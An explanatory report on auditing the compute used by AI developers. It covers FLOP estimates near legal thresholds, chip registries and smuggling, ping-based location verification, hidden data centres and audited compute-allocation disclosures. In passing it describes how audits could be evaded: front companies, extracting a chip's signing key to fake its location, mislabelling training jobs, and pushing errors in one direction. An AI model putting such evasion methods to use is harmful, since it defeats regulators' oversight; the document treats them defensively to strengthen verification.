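# Auditing the compute used in AI research and development: methods, and the objections from privacy, commercial secrecy and national sovereignty

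## What a compute audit has to establish

A compute audit is an outside check on how much computing power an AI developer has, what it used that power for, and whether any of that use exceeded a legal or agreed limit. "Compute" means the work that AI chips do, measured in arithmetic operations or hours of chip time. The auditor may be a government inspector, a private firm, a company that rents out chips, or another state. The audited party is usually an AI company but sometimes a government.

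An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers by running a huge body of text and other data through the model, measuring its errors, and adjusting the weights to reduce them. Inference runs the finished model to produce outputs, such as answers to customers' questions. Training a leading model occupies thousands of chips on one job for weeks or months, while inference involves many small jobs that can run wherever a chip is free. But the same chips do both, and the distinction has become less clear because much of the work in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model learns from its own attempts at tasks, is itself inference. An auditor who finds a building full of chips therefore learns how much training they could do, but little about what they were used for.

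The usual measure of a training run is its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. American laws and bills mostly set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the standard reference chip, peaks at a little under 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so a single H100 at peak speed would take about 3,200 years to reach that threshold. Chip time is more convenient for totals that combine many jobs. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, and different chips can be added together by converting them into "H100-equivalents".

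### Why regulators count compute

Regulators worry about what a model can do, and compute is only a proxy for that. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, explains that techniques for looking inside a model are too weak to prove anything about it to a sceptical outsider, whereas compute leaves physical traces. Developers of the most capable models cannot do without compute, and the amount they use in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters of chips are easier to spot than data or algorithms. Chips can't be copied like files, so a government can withhold them as well as count them. Few companies own enough chips to matter, and a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

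LawAI, a legal research institute, warned in comments on California's draft policy report that training-compute thresholds may go out of date as algorithms improve, as developers train small models on the outputs of large ones, and as more of a system's ability comes from compute spent at inference. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommends that the government single out developers rather than individual models, because today's systems owe their abilities to a mix of the base model, the software around it and compute. By contrast, LawAI preferred, at least for now, a compute threshold combined with other measures over a threshold set at the level of the developer.

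The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the same advocacy group's own federal scheme still requires someone to count training operations. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), which Americans for Responsible Innovation drew up three months later, does cover developers, but only those that have carried out a 10^26 FLOP training run and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

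### Two estimates of one training run

A developer knows its model's design and can estimate from that. Text enters a model as tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working back through the model to find the corrections costs about twice as much again, or four more. Hence the design estimate:

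training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

An outsider who can see the building but not the model has to start from the machines. The hardware estimate is

training FLOP ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

where utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into the training arithmetic. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so the share is well below one.

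Two good-faith estimates of the compute used in the same training run can fall on opposite sides of a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, leaving it unclear whether the law applies. For a model with 400 billion parameters and a training set of 40 trillion tokens, the design estimate is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 4% under the threshold. If the run occupied 50,000 H100s for 60 days, at a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second per chip and a utilisation of 40%, the hardware estimate is about 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the threshold.

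Nearly all of the difficulty comes from the utilisation figure. At 39% the same cluster falls just under the threshold, and at about 37.5% the two estimates agree. An outsider who uses 40% is guessing from what comparable runs achieve. The developer can do better, but developers usually calculate utilisation by dividing the design estimate by the compute the chips could have delivered at peak, which makes the two estimates agree by construction. An auditor who wants to test the design estimate against the hardware estimate needs a utilisation figure that wasn't derived from the design estimate.

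Other differences are matters of definition. The 60 days include time the chips spent redoing work lost in crashes, which is included in the hardware estimate but not in the design estimate. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula should include only that fraction. A 400-billion-parameter model that used a tenth of its parameters per token would come out at a tenth of the FLOP calculated from its total parameter count. An H100's peak speed is about twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic, so an auditor who assumes the wrong number format will be off by a factor of about two.

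An audit also has to establish what counts as part of "the run." The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill before Congress, adds the compute used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification to that of the original training. In the example, the developer has 4 × 10^24 FLOP to spare, so a reinforcement-learning stage using just over 4% as much compute as the original training would put the model over the threshold. The bill's definition does not specify how to estimate compute. These details do not matter for a model ten times above or below a threshold, but close to it, a single number without a range and a stated method cannot establish which side the model is on.

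### Declared and undeclared use

If the auditor and the developer agree that the 60-day run used 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, they have still accounted for only one job. Fifty thousand chips running all year supply 438 million GPU-hours, and this run used 72 million of them, about 16%. The rest would be enough for five more runs of the same size.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into two tasks. The first is to check the uses of compute that the audited party has declared. The auditor must confirm that the declared models and outputs were produced in the way the party claims, and that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require. The second task is to show that there are no undeclared uses. For this, the auditor must account for everything that known data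 centres did and establish that nobody is running a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

An audit has to succeed at both tasks. An auditor could re-run every declared job, find each one accurately reported, and still miss a forbidden run in an undeclared building. Even a perfect census of chips would not show whether those 72 million GPU-hours went into one training run or into answering customers. Any further rule also depends on detecting undeclared use. Some proposals would limit the compute that goes into AI research itself, such as the think tank IFP's idea of shifting resources away from automated research once it passes a danger threshold. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company can get around practically any such limit by doing the prohibited work on compute that nobody is effectively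 monitoring.

Baker and colleagues keep the audit manageable by limiting it to large-scale use, meaning thousands of AI chips over multiple months, which excludes university groups and small firms. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, from security features in the chips to whistleblower programmes, and judge that parties could probably circumvent the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They also note that proving a developer trained a model with fewer than some number of operations shows only that the developer followed a technical rule, and that a separate argument is needed to show the rule reduces any danger.

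Baker and colleagues suggest treating an audited party's refusal to cooperate as a presumptive sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do, or making it a separate procedural offence. How refusal is treated matters because an auditor will seldom catch a forbidden run in progress. More often, the evidence will be a gap in the records that the audited party is unwilling to explain.

### Who asks for figures today

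The laws in force use compute mainly as a threshold. A developer whose model exceeds it takes on duties, most of which concern safety practices rather than compute.

| Instrument | Compute line | What crossing it brings | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk; notice to the European Commission | Law; these duties began to apply in August 2025 |
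| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework for large developers | Law; in effect since January 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports; framework, registration and annual audit for large developers | Bill in House committees |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint | 10^26 FLOP plus $100 million in yearly training spending | Federal safety standards, government examination, quarterly filings on automated research | Proposal |
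| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Reports to the Commerce Department | Rescinded in January 2025 |

The European threshold creates a presumption, so a provider whose model crosses it may still argue that the model poses no systemic risk. California's law is at an early stage of implementation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's logic as letting companies design and disclose their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. The paper lists the choice of which companies to cover among the first decisions the state faces. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier-AI laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

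There is no federal statute. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are the lead sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced and referred to committee on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. On 9 October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) still listed it among several competing proposals in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. If the bill passed, it might replace the state rules more than add to them, because its preemption clause targets laws like the California, New York and Illinois statutes, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

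The bill's annual audit checks whether a large developer complies with its own published safety framework, so it is not a compute audit. A company counts as large only if it has already trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and also meets revenue and spending tests. The developer in the worked example, relying on its design estimate, would conclude that it had no obligations and would never be audited. The bill also lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Raising it makes sense if cheaper chips bring harmless firms above the threshold, but officials would need to lower it if better algorithms let smaller runs produce dangerous models.

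Americans for Responsible Innovation comes closer to asking about compute itself. Its August blueprint proposes that developers file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own research, including the share of compute used for autonomous work. The group prefers such figures because an auditor can check them, and it treats developers' own estimates, such as how many researcher-hours the AI replaced, as supplementary. In October it proposed a framework under which firms would disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Neither document has legal force.

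The executive branch has moved away from public compute thresholds. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set the 10^26 reporting threshold, and in September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed mandatory reports on computing clusters as well as models (Insurance Journal, 2024). The cluster reports would have let the government compare declared runs with the capacity available, which a report on a single model cannot do. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. His administration completed a voluntary framework for testing models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the range of models it covers was still unknown.

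Nearly every number in this system therefore starts as a self-report. The developer supplies the parameter count, token count, utilisation and FLOP total, and initially decides whether it has crossed the threshold. European and Californian officials can question what they receive, but neither law provides for routine outside measurement of a training run. The UN Scientific Advisory Board states that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. Spending and revenue thresholds are easier to verify because financial auditors already check a company's books, while no comparable profession checks its FLOP totals.

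### Three degrees of trust

How much an audit has to prove depends on who is checking whom. A regulator checking a domestic company can rely on the law for much of the proof, because the state can demand records, send examiners, protect whistleblowers and punish lies. Under the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a developer would face penalties for knowingly making false statements or failing to keep the required records, but not for an honest mistake that it corrected. An auditor backed by such powers can start from the company's own logs and look for inconsistencies. Most of the trust has to come from the company, which hands over sensitive figures and relies on the government to keep them safe. The blueprint would exempt trade secrets in the filings from freedom-of-information requests.

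A compute provider, meaning a company that owns data centres and rents out chips, knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long because it bills for them, so it can make a rough hardware estimate without asking anyone. It does not usually know how many parameters the model has or how many tokens it was trained on. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the provider would verify the notice before granting access to the chips. The board compares this with the duty of banks to check their customers' identities. A weakness of the scheme is that a provider, like a bank, earns money from the customers it is supposed to police. A developer that owns its data centres also has no outside provider to report on it.

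Rival states have no common court and little goodwill. Each will suspect the other of tampering with the chips or the measuring devices, and of using inspections as a cover for espionage. The UN Scientific Advisory Board concludes that verification between such parties would need hardware that detects tampering, joint examination of hardware and software for back doors, and tighter security along the whole supply chain. Experts disagree about whether building verification into the chips could work between states. The board reports that some estimate it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible. As Baker and colleagues note, a state that restrains itself while its rival cheats may end up at a strategic disadvantage, so evidence that would satisfy a domestic regulator may not be enough.

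Objections from privacy, commercial secrecy and national sovereignty recur in all of these settings, with different force in each. Critics say that records of who ran which job, and when, expose a provider's customers and a developer's staff. Companies fear that figures on chips, run lengths and utilisation may let a competitor work out their methods and plans. Governments object that foreign inspectors or devices in their data centres would intrude on their domestic affairs and could reveal strategic capacity to a rival.

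## Counting the chips and finding where they are

An audit of workloads covers only the chips the auditor knows about, so the inventory has to come first. At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so about 8,000 could reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold in twelve months. A developer that declares 50,000 H100s could therefore reach it in a year using hidden chips equal to only 16% of the declared number.

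Smugglers do move stocks of that size. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a deal, first reported by Bloomberg, in which more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, with as much combined compute as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. If each chip performed as well as one H100, the whole stock could complete more than fifty threshold-sized runs a year.

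The estimate is uncertain. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whom Tavenner interviewed, explains that indictments and press investigations have exposed over ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum. Researchers then have to model the undetected smuggling. The true total is twice the known one if half of all smuggling goes undetected, and ten times if 90% does. Nobody knows which figure is closer.

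### What each kind of record can miss

The best place to start counting is with the manufacturers, because few companies design and make advanced chips. Their production figures give an upper limit on how many chips exist, and their sales records show who first bought them. But a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the company that uses it, and the first buyer may be a front. Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. To find where restricted Nvidia chips ended up, *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) had to combine Chinese government records with Southeast Asian trade data and corporate filings. The trails led through university purchases, transshipment in Southeast Asia and the owners of a chip importer with $4.6 billion in trade.

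Sales records can also overstate the compute in use. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong this autumn. An auditor who counted them as running would badly overestimate what their buyers could train.

A chip registry would track each chip beyond its first sale. It would list the chip's identity number, owner and expected location, and sellers would have to report every sale. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends combining a central registry with remote location checks. The checks show where a chip is and the registry shows where it should be, so a chip found in Malaysia is suspicious only if it was recorded as belonging in Texas. However, a registry can't recover chips that disappeared before it was set up, and an entry will be out of date if the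 owner sells the chip without reporting it.

Auditors can also count chips from the buyer's side, using purchase and lease contracts. For a domestic company, these are probably the best evidence available, because invoices and lease obligations already go through a financial audit. The Russian deal works out at roughly $37,000 a chip, and a company would struggle to hide $300 million in its accounts, though a state might not. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest that banks flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware and that governments compare the payments with customs data. They expect violators to respond by using shell companies. Customs data also misses chips made inside the country. Some large contracts state capacity in megawatts or dollars, which an auditor must then convert into a number of chips.

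The power supply to a known site limits how many chips it can run. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server, networking and cooling, so a 100-megawatt connection supports roughly 71,000 of them. Wasil and colleagues think an accurate measure of the energy reaching a data centre would give a reasonable estimate of the FLOP performed there, but warn that coarse readings may reveal only large violations. A grid meter does not distinguish AI chips from other heavy loads, and it misses any power the site generates for itself.

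Satellite images help find undeclared sites. Commercial satellites resolve details smaller than a metre, which is enough to identify specialised cooling units, and infrared images reveal waste heat. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to evaluate what states report about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. But the images don't show how many chips a building contains, and a builder can hide both the building and its heat. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement, less robust than any of their six main layers.

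Only a site visit can directly prove that the chips exist and are at their documented locations. Inspectors do not need to read every serial number. If 5% of the declared chips are missing from their racks, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip, because the chance of including none is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. This sample tests only the declared list. To find undeclared chips, inspectors have to walk through every room and arrive with little warning. The Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling, would accept "periodic on-site audits" as one way to comply. Rehman (2026), writing as a layperson in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" does not require random or short-notice visits, so a site could remove incriminating hardware before the auditors arrive. The objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors established the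 need for such visits long ago.

### Bounding a chip's distance from a delay

Visiting every site is slow, so several proposals have the chip prove its whereabouts remotely. The leading method is ping-based location verification:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret cryptographic key on the chip and keeps a matching public key, with which anyone can check the chip's signature.
2. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
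3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. Because the number was random, nobody could have prepared the reply in advance.
5. The landmark converts the delay into a maximum distance, and other landmarks repeat the test to narrow the area.

The conversion is

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip delay ÷ 2

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives the signed reply after 8 milliseconds. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond and nothing is faster, so the signal travelled at most 2,400 km there and back, and the chip is within 1,200 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, and the mainland is farther, so the chip is in neither. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, which would put the chip within 800 km. A cautious auditor would still use the 1,200 km limit,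 because the signal may have travelled by radio, at close to full light speed.

Congested networks, indirect cable routes and the time the chip spends signing its reply all add delay, so measurement errors only make the chip look farther away than it is. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near. A slow reply proves very little and is not in itself evidence of smuggling. For example, a reply after 20 milliseconds would give a radius of 3,000 km, which includes both Singapore and Hong Kong. A missing reply is also ambiguous, since a chip needs power and a network connection to respond. Avellar notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the method reveals little about chips while they are being shipped or stored, which is when many of them change hands.

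The test locates the key, not the chip, so someone who extracted the key could answer from a permitted country after the chip had left it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls protecting this key the main security issue. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) instead proposes recognising each chip by physical peculiarities of its hardware. In small-scale tests, this method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but it remains open whether the fingerprints would stay distinct across hundreds of thousands of chips.

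### CSET's assessment

In October 2026 Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published *Tracking AI Chips*, CSET's study of location verification as a way to enforce export controls. They compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, and required that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. According to Tavenner, only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, including location by satellite navigation and by the networks a chip connects to.

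The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios under varying conditions, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. CSET concludes that the most effective approach would probably be a ping system supplemented by a small number of physical inspections.

That ranking suits export enforcement, whose purpose Feldgoise describes as detecting and disrupting large smuggling rings. A steady supply of good leads is enough for that. A compute auditor, however, has to put an upper limit on how many chips are missing. The chips that never reply matter most in setting that limit, and someone usually has to go and look for them.

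A global system would need between 39 and 500 landmarks, according to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), which draws on the CSET report. Ordinary software could do the signing, and this is the cheapest and least secure option. Dedicated hardware is the safest, but it can't help with chips already sold. CSET recommended a compromise, which was to update the chip's firmware, the low-level code that runs the device. The signing would rely on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the chip that the machine's owner cannot read, and not every export-controlled chip has one. Locations are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to the CSET figure relayed in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so pings can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. At light speed, 20 miles corresponds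 to a timing error of only a fifth of a millisecond.

The R Street Institute opposes the scheme on security grounds. It argues that a new network path into the protected area would weaken the part of the chip that customers rely on for confidentiality, and that attackers could flood the landmarks with traffic or manipulate the delays. The danger to the chip depends a good deal on the design. A function that only signs a random number gives an attacker much less to exploit than one that accepts commands, but even a narrow function needs outside testing before anyone installs it on hundreds of thousands of machines.

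Cost is a weaker objection. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives an estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. IAPS had earlier estimated that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Both figures are far below the price of one threshold-sized cluster.

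The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, publicly called the Chip Security Act's tracking mandates "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. In November, negotiators were still considering whether to include the bill in the annual defence act. The version Rehman examined would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

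Nvidia has begun to impose something similar on part of its market. On 30 November it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for proving a chip's identity and location. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that its records feed audits by the Commerce Department. Nvidia has not given a start date. It has also not said how many chips it has sold in total, so outsiders cannot work out what share the tool covers. Voltgrid News adds that the signed reports work only on Nvidia's two newest chip families. That leaves out the H100s and H200s that make up much of the existing stock.

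### Inspectors compared with on-chip checks

Scher and Thiergart compare physical inspections with on-chip checks. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. This requires no new technology and works on chips of any age, but inspectors inside a building also learn about its layout and equipment. An on-chip check can reveal as little as the chip's general location, but it requires new chips or an added processor, with better protection against tampering than today's chips have.

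Inspections and location pings require different kinds of trust. The host of an inspection must trust the inspectors to be discreet, while the inspectors can rely largely on what they see. With pings, the auditor must trust the chip's designer, the holder of the key records and whoever runs the landmarks. A US regulator checking American chips may accept this, but a rival government would have much more reason to doubt the results. Some states refuse both inspectors and trackers.

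Both approaches depend on the supply chain. Scher and Thiergart point out that an inspection regime fails if smuggled chips never reach a declared site, and an on-chip regime fails if the factory ships chips without genuine security features. Wasil and colleagues expect no single method to be foolproof and would combine several with different weaknesses. For a domestic audit, contracts with unannounced visits would already catch most gaps. Pings add the most where chips are abroad and spread among many small owners.

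### How large a hidden data centre could be

The power a forbidden run would draw and the time it would take give a rough answer. The figures below assume H100s running at 40% utilisation and drawing 1.4 kilowatts each.

| Hidden H100s | Power | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 8 years |
| 8,000 | 11 megawatts | 1 year |
| 20,000 | 28 megawatts | 5 months |
| 50,000 | 70 megawatts | 2 months |
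| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 1 month |

An 11-megawatt site is no bigger than many ordinary commercial data centres. Its electricity use and appearance from above would not single it out, so the auditor's best chance of finding it is a discrepancy in the records of chip sales. A site of 70 megawatts or more needs a substantial grid connection and a large cooling plant, so there is a fair chance of discovering it through utilities, builders or satellite images. Sites probably become hard to hide somewhere between these two sizes. That threshold is lower for a company that must buy its power from a utility than for a state that owns the utility.

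Two trends make violations harder to detect. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so every power figure in the table will shrink. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, so Scher and Thiergart think auditors may have to monitor sites of around 5,000 chips. This is one reason they prefer tracking chips through the narrow supply chain to searching for secret buildings. However, a small hidden cluster has to run for a year or more, during which its staff may reveal it while algorithms and rival models improve.

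### Assigning the chips to a developer

An auditor with a list of chips and their locations still has to decide whose they are. A developer might own 20,000 chips at home and 10,000 through a foreign subsidiary, rent out 5,000 of these all year, and lease another 30,000 from a provider for four months. Counted by ownership, it has 30,000 chips, and an inspector who arrives after the lease ends will find no more than that. Counted by use, it has 25,000 of its own chips for the whole year plus leased time equal to 10,000 chips for a year, which makes 35,000 chip-years, or about 307 million GPU-hours. The lease alone supplies 88 million GPU-hours, more than the 72 million needed for the 60-day run in the earlier example.

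An audit inventory should count GPU-hours over a period and assign each one to the company that chose the workload. Chip owners would report the hours they rented out, tenants would report the hours they rented, and the two reports should agree. A parent company would have to include its subsidiaries' hours, wherever those subsidiaries are.

Location checks do little to show who is using a chip or for what. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be running regional cloud services for an American company or might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A ping from the chip would look the same in both cases. The problem is growing because renting chips remotely has become the easiest way around export limits, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape*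 (Tang and Tran, 2026). Auditors need the provider's billing records and the identity of whoever is behind the customer. If the provider and customer are in different countries, each regulator may receive only half of the record, and the rented hours will be missing from the developer's total unless the two regulators share their information.

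## Recording what a company's chips are used for

Once an auditor has worked out how many GPU-hours belong to a developer, that total can serve as one side of an account. Compute accounting means matching every recorded workload against the capacity of the known chips, so that the auditor can put a limit on whatever is left over:

unexplained GPU-hours = (chips × hours in the period) − recorded workloads − proven idle time

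A company with 500,000 H100-equivalents has 168 million GPU-hours available in two weeks. If its records cover 150 million and it can show that chips stood idle for another 12 million, 6 million are unexplained, and no unrecorded job on those chips can have used more than that. The account uses chip time rather than FLOP because the total number of hours is fixed, while total FLOP depends on utilisation, which varies from job to job.

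A company's record of its chip use can add up and still be false. If staff label a training run as customer service, the total is still correct. An auditor therefore has to check the labels as well as the total, and the labels are harder to check.

### How the VCAD proposal works

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants to slow the development of advanced AI, published a scheme for verified compute allocation disclosures (VCADs). A VCAD is a regular, externally audited report of how a company divides its compute among purposes. Lifland made the general case for VCADs, and a week later Dean and Larsen (2026) set out a procedure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

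The company begins by logging every job it runs. Each entry has the chip type, the time window and the GPU-hours, plus details that depend on the kind of work:

| Workload | Further details in the log | Links to other jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development (R&D) | Owner, code, datasets | Jobs and AI agents it started; the agent that started it |
| Serving customers | Customer's access key, model, tokens, whether the output feeds into training | None |
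| Internal inference | Internal access key, model, tokens, whether the output feeds into training | Research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner, model, tokens | The workloads it monitored |

The log also keeps inference transcripts, except where a customer's contract forbids it. One sample entry attributes 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips to a named employee and lists the training script and dataset. Linking each job to these details matters because AI agents now start many jobs themselves. One request from an engineer may set off dozens of experiments, and without the links an auditor would see only small, seemingly unrelated jobs.

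Next the company converts the compute of its different chips into one unit, and the choice of conversion rate can change research's measured share. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 but reads its memory about 1.43 times as fast, which helps a good deal in serving customers. If a company does research on 100,000 H100s and serves customers with 100,000 H200s, research takes 50% of its compute measured by arithmetic speed, but 41% measured by memory speed. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion ratios so that outsiders can redo the calculation. It would be even better if an auditor fixed the ratios before the company decides which chips to use for which work.

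The company then sorts the jobs into capabilities work, which makes AI systems more capable, and everything else. Dean and Larsen expect AI classifiers to do part of the sorting and people to do the rest.

Finally, the company estimates its idle compute, which includes spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use. This estimate needs separate evidence, such as maintenance records or power readings. If the company instead subtracts its logged jobs from its capacity and calls the difference "idle", the account will always balance and the check is useless.

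Dean and Larsen give an example of the finished account. The last column applies their percentages to 500,000 H100-equivalents over two weeks.

| Use | Share | GPU-hours (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 31.9 |
| Serving customers, and also trained on | 2% | 3.4 |
| Safeguards (models that check for misuse) | 4% | 6.7 |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 107.5 |
| Other R&D | 4% | 6.7 |
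| Idle | 7% | 11.8 |

The 2% line counts towards capabilities because the company uses those conversations to improve its models. This brings the capabilities total to 66%. Internal inference has no line of its own. Evaluations, coding agents and a model's practice attempts in reinforcement learning each go under the R&D heading that fits their purpose.

The company would publish these shares, perhaps every two weeks, with the method behind them, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of the compute outside that category belonged in it, 30 draws would have a 96% chance of including at least one misplaced project (1 − 0.9^30). At 2%, the chance is 45% for a single report but passes 90% after four. Readers would also have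 to recognise a misplaced project from its description, and it is optimistic to expect this when the company writes the description.

Lifland considers the outside check essential and publication only desirable. A company worried about what competitors might learn from published shares could therefore show the account only to the auditor, but competitors would then have less reason to believe that it was showing restraint.

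### What counts as capabilities research

Dean and Larsen define capabilities compute as any compute that improves capabilities, even if the same work also improves safety. The clear cases are training stronger models, generating or filtering training data, and running experiments to improve algorithms. Dean and Larsen concede that a precise definition is hard to give, but argue that the exact boundary matters little as long as nobody can make large capability gains with compute that falls outside the definition.

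For safety purposes, a team might test whether a half-trained model can assist cyberattacks, but colleagues can also use the scores to judge whether the latest training method worked. A log may not show which purpose a job served. One of the sample entries ties 12,400 GPU-hours to an evaluation script and a set of reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks on which models train. The file names are consistent with either measuring a model or preparing to improve one. To tell which, an auditor would have to find out who received the results.

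Work that makes a model run more efficiently is also hard to classify. The company could reasonably call it product development, because customers benefit from faster software. But the same software reduces the compute needed for each practice attempt in reinforcement learning, so the company can do more research with a fixed allowance of compute.

A customer conversation can even change category after the account covering it has been issued. For example, a conversation counted as ordinary customer service in March would change category if someone added it to a training set in June. Under the proposal, this applies even if the conversation is paraphrased before training. The auditor would have to trace training data back to its origins and correct old accounts.

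In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) take the regulator's perspective and seek a definition that would still slow AI progress after companies have relabelled whatever they can, and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet both requirements, but they exclude some narrow safety research and product development so that companies can still spend compute on safety and the public keeps access to the models. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than leave out research that advances capabilities. They also ignore jobs that need little compute.

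That preference suits an auditor, but if doubtful safety experiments count against a limit on research, they compete with model training for the same allowance, and a company near the limit may well drop the experiments first. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier set of proposals from August 2026, offers a way around this. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of compute on safety research and publish its code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that did capabilities research under this heading would fund the work alone but share the benefit with every competitor. The auditor would then have to check only that the work was published, not what it was for. But companies won't want to use their best models and methods in experiments they must publish, so the safety research may be less relevant to the systems that matter.

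### What an error of 6% would allow

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method could verify a slowdown. A binding limit would give companies a strong motive to cheat, and the method depends heavily on the company's own logs and labels. They list seven attacks on it. Two of these, using compute outside the company and misclassifying capabilities work, can happen without anyone telling an outright lie. They want each report to state explicitly that the company is doing neither.

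Larsen and Dean (2026) argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under such pressure. The figure comes from their reasoning about how those measures would perform, and nobody has measured it in a working audit. They published the proposal in a hurry, and they write in the blog version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, that they are not very confident in any given detail. A good test would be for a company to plant mislabelled jobs in its own logs and count how many the auditors find.

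The accuracy of any such figure depends heavily on how the separate errors combine. Suppose an audit could be off by 2% on the number of chips, 2% on the labels and 2% on outside compute. If these are honest, independent mistakes, they partly cancel, and the typical total error is about 3.5%. A company trying to deceive the auditor will push all three errors in the same direction, for a total of 6%.

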